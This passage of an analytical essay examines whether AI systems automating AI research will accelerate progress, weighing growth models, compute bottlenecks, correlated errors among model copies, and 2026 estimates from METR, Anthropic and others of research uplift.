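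In Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, these copies work in research and in the rest of the economy, and they can perform a larger share of the tasks as effective compute grows. The additional labour improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. Davidson's best guess was that it would take roughly three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

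Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do with it. Suppose A doubles r times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each new doubling of A then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if copies do all the research, doubling A also lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so research goes twice as fast:

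time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling (months) | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 87 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

In later work, Davidson and others treat r as the crucial unknown and find values both above and below 1 plausible. If r is above 1, the formula implies infinite progress in a finite time. Real software would reach limits before then, so the formula can describe only the first several doublings.

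Estimating r from history is hard because software progress is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of its rate by close to a factor of ten. It adds that much of what looked like better algorithms may have been better data, or a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The second possibility would weaken the loop, because a million copies on a fixed set of chips can't get the full benefit of an innovation that helps only at greater scale.

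### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Researchers have ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Copies supply the first of these and use up the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

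With 100 times as much labour and the same number of chips, software progress is 100^0.55 = 12.6 times as fast. When A doubles, the number of copies doubles, but research speeds up only by a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46. The condition for acceleration is therefore stricter. If r measures the return to labour and compute together, it now has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

Even this may be too optimistic, because in Greenblatt's formula enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Another standard formula in economics treats the two more like flour and eggs:

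speed = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/research compute)

Under this formula, 100 times the labour makes progress 2.2 times as fast, and infinitely many researchers would add almost nothing more. The two formulas give nearly the same results for small changes, so it is hard to tell from the last few years which one is right, but they give completely different results for a million copies.

The truth probably lies between them. Researchers with plenty of time and few chips can test ideas on smaller models, check code before running it and learn more from old results, but they eventually need to find out whether an idea works at full size. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, AI develops its successors without people, and the pace depends only on computing power (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

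### Shared mistakes, waiting and slow institutions

A thousand people bring a thousand different educations to a problem, while a thousand copies bring one. If the correlation between two copies' errors is ρ, averaging the judgements of n copies leaves an error variance of

variance of one copy × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between copies' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the combined judgment of a thousand copies is only about as good as that of two independent experts of the same quality. Developers can lower ρ by giving copies different instructions or by mixing models from different companies. Shared errors also do less harm when a computer can check the answer, because only one copy has to get it right.

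Choosing what to work on is harder to check, and models are still weak at it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches, though a proposal can be good even if nobody publishes anything like it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In an Anthropic test of picking the better of two AI safety proposals, experienced researchers agreed with the reference answers 77% of the time and the model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If a model's choices were biased,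 all its copies would make the same mistakes.

Waiting sets another limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies can divide up the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the work can't be divided among copies, even a million copies speed up a project by less than a factor of ten. Running each copy faster shortens the thinking in that tenth, but it doesn't shorten a training run that needs three months on the available chips.

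Institutions may be slower still. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most companies. It is weaker for the abilities of the next model, because an AI company can reorganise its own research without waiting for anyone else. But it applies there too when progress requires new power stations, chip factories or outside data.

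### Byrnes's route through a new algorithm

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of inborn rewards Marblestone relies on, expects sudden progress for a different reason. In the 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argues that AI that can do everything people can will come from a more brain-like learning algorithm, not from large language models. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with essentially the same brains, so Byrnes infers that the brain's algorithm is general enough to master new fields without redesign. The genome has room for only a fairly short description of that algorithm. Byrnes guesses that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, they may need no more than about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

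This route doesn't depend on r, because the jump comes before AI has done much research. But what happens after the jump depends on copying. At the average speed of Grok 4's training, 100,000 H100 chips perform 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, those chips could run 56,000 brain-like learners at human speed. Across Carlsmith's range, the number would be between 560 and 5.6 million. Unlike brains, these learners could pool what they learned.

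A brain-like learner might still need a long education. If it needs 30 years of experience, it could get through that in under four months at 100 times human speed, provided the experience comes from text, recordings or simulations. Experience of the physical world can't be sped up like that.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that so little work would separate the first promising version from a very capable one. Backpropagation was well known by 1986 but needed decades of better chips, data and tuning before it produced anything like a chatbot. Predictive coding needed years of work to get from small pictures to ImageNet. Byrnes can reply that much of that time was spent waiting for hardware that now exists, and that AI systems could do much of the tuning. But a correct algorithm with the wrong settings can look like a failure for years, so it may be hard to tell that only 30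 person-years of work remain until somebody has done them.

Language models might find the brain-like algorithm before human researchers do. They have kept improving since Byrnes wrote, and they now do a good deal of AI research. If they do find it, the sudden jump he describes would come on top of the gradual acceleration.

### How fast research went at Anthropic

The best evidence on the gradual route comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

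Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

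AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. After an earlier jump, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might just be catching up with its rivals, or might have trained an unusually large model, which it couldn't do every few months. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the later acceleration. They tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

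Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. If labour and research compute both rise by a factor f, Greenblatt's formula gives

f^0.55 × f^0.45 = f

so on a logarithmic scale 45% of the gain comes from the chips. Allowing for such an expansion, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could answer that AI deserves credit for the extra chips too, since they were worth buying only because of it. For a forecast the distinction matters, because a company can't go on expanding its research compute at any speed it likes, and because the expansion would have helped human researchers as well.

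### How much faster the researchers became

If overall progress doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Effective compute grows at the combined rate of training compute and software efficiency. If software used to supply half the growth and training compute goes on growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

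½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

If software used to supply two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because some of the acceleration may have other causes. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the labour uplift by late 2026 is about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

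Tadepalli's objection would lower these numbers. If software improved three times as fast, but Anthropic had twice the research compute it would otherwise have had, the necessary uplift would be 3²/2 = 4.5 instead of 9.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the other end. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, then

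researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how useful extra code is without more of everything else. It varies so little because researchers would not have written eight times as much code if other work strictly limited its value.

The eightfold figure is less reliable, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Dividing by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code then gives an uplift of about two. Researchers also use AI to write things they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, even an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), and doubling the pace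 requires an uplift of 3.5.

Kwa's estimate uses figures from several months earlier than Cotra's and includes only help with coding, which may explain some of the gap between 2.5 and 10. The rest of the gap shows how little anyone can infer about researchers from the overall speed of progress, because small changes in the exponents or in research compute change the estimate severalfold.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow how far AI is building its successors.

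The share of research work that Claude leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If the 26% it leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because nobody may otherwise have done some of the work it leads. If the ratings are consistent, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the current level.

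### More copies or better models

Developers could already make hundreds of thousands of copies of their models in 2024. By the count above, Llama 3 could have done the work of a small city that year, if generating tokens were the same as doing research. Yet METR dates the start of the faster progress at Anthropic to October 2025. Anthropic had more chips to run copies on by then, but the main difference was that each copy was more capable.

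METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested the effect of a better model in a small pilot trial. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial used a single task whose outcome a computer can easily measure, so the figure may not carry over to other research.

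A better model can also ease the shortage of computing power by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each run could use up to 40 hours of H100 time and last up to 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two per problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

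Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In Greenblatt's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45 = 1.45, about as much as doubling the number of researchers. More productive experiments would get around the bottleneck in a way that extra copies can't.

The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage over experts may be slight. The trend is also unclear. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, compared with every 14 months before. It shows no such change when measured by final scores, and still doubles about every 14.6 months. The two measures may differ because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a model that does slightly better can pass the expert's score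 much earlier. Sherburn gave the models their problems, so TasteVal does not test how well they choose questions, which Hall and Myers found to be a weakness.

That choice may also be improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

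Good evidence on the returns from running many copies is much harder to find. Google said in 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and called for independent evaluation. Even a successful demonstration would not show how much worse a tenth as many agents would have done. To measure that, researchers would have to vary only the number of copies, keeping the model and the computing power available for experiments the same.

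The estimates of uplift don't measure copying either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration of labour as equivalent in usefulness to every employee working four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Cotra uses the same idea and stresses that a tenfold uplift is worth far more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. The same doubt would apply to copies that are no better or faster than those people.
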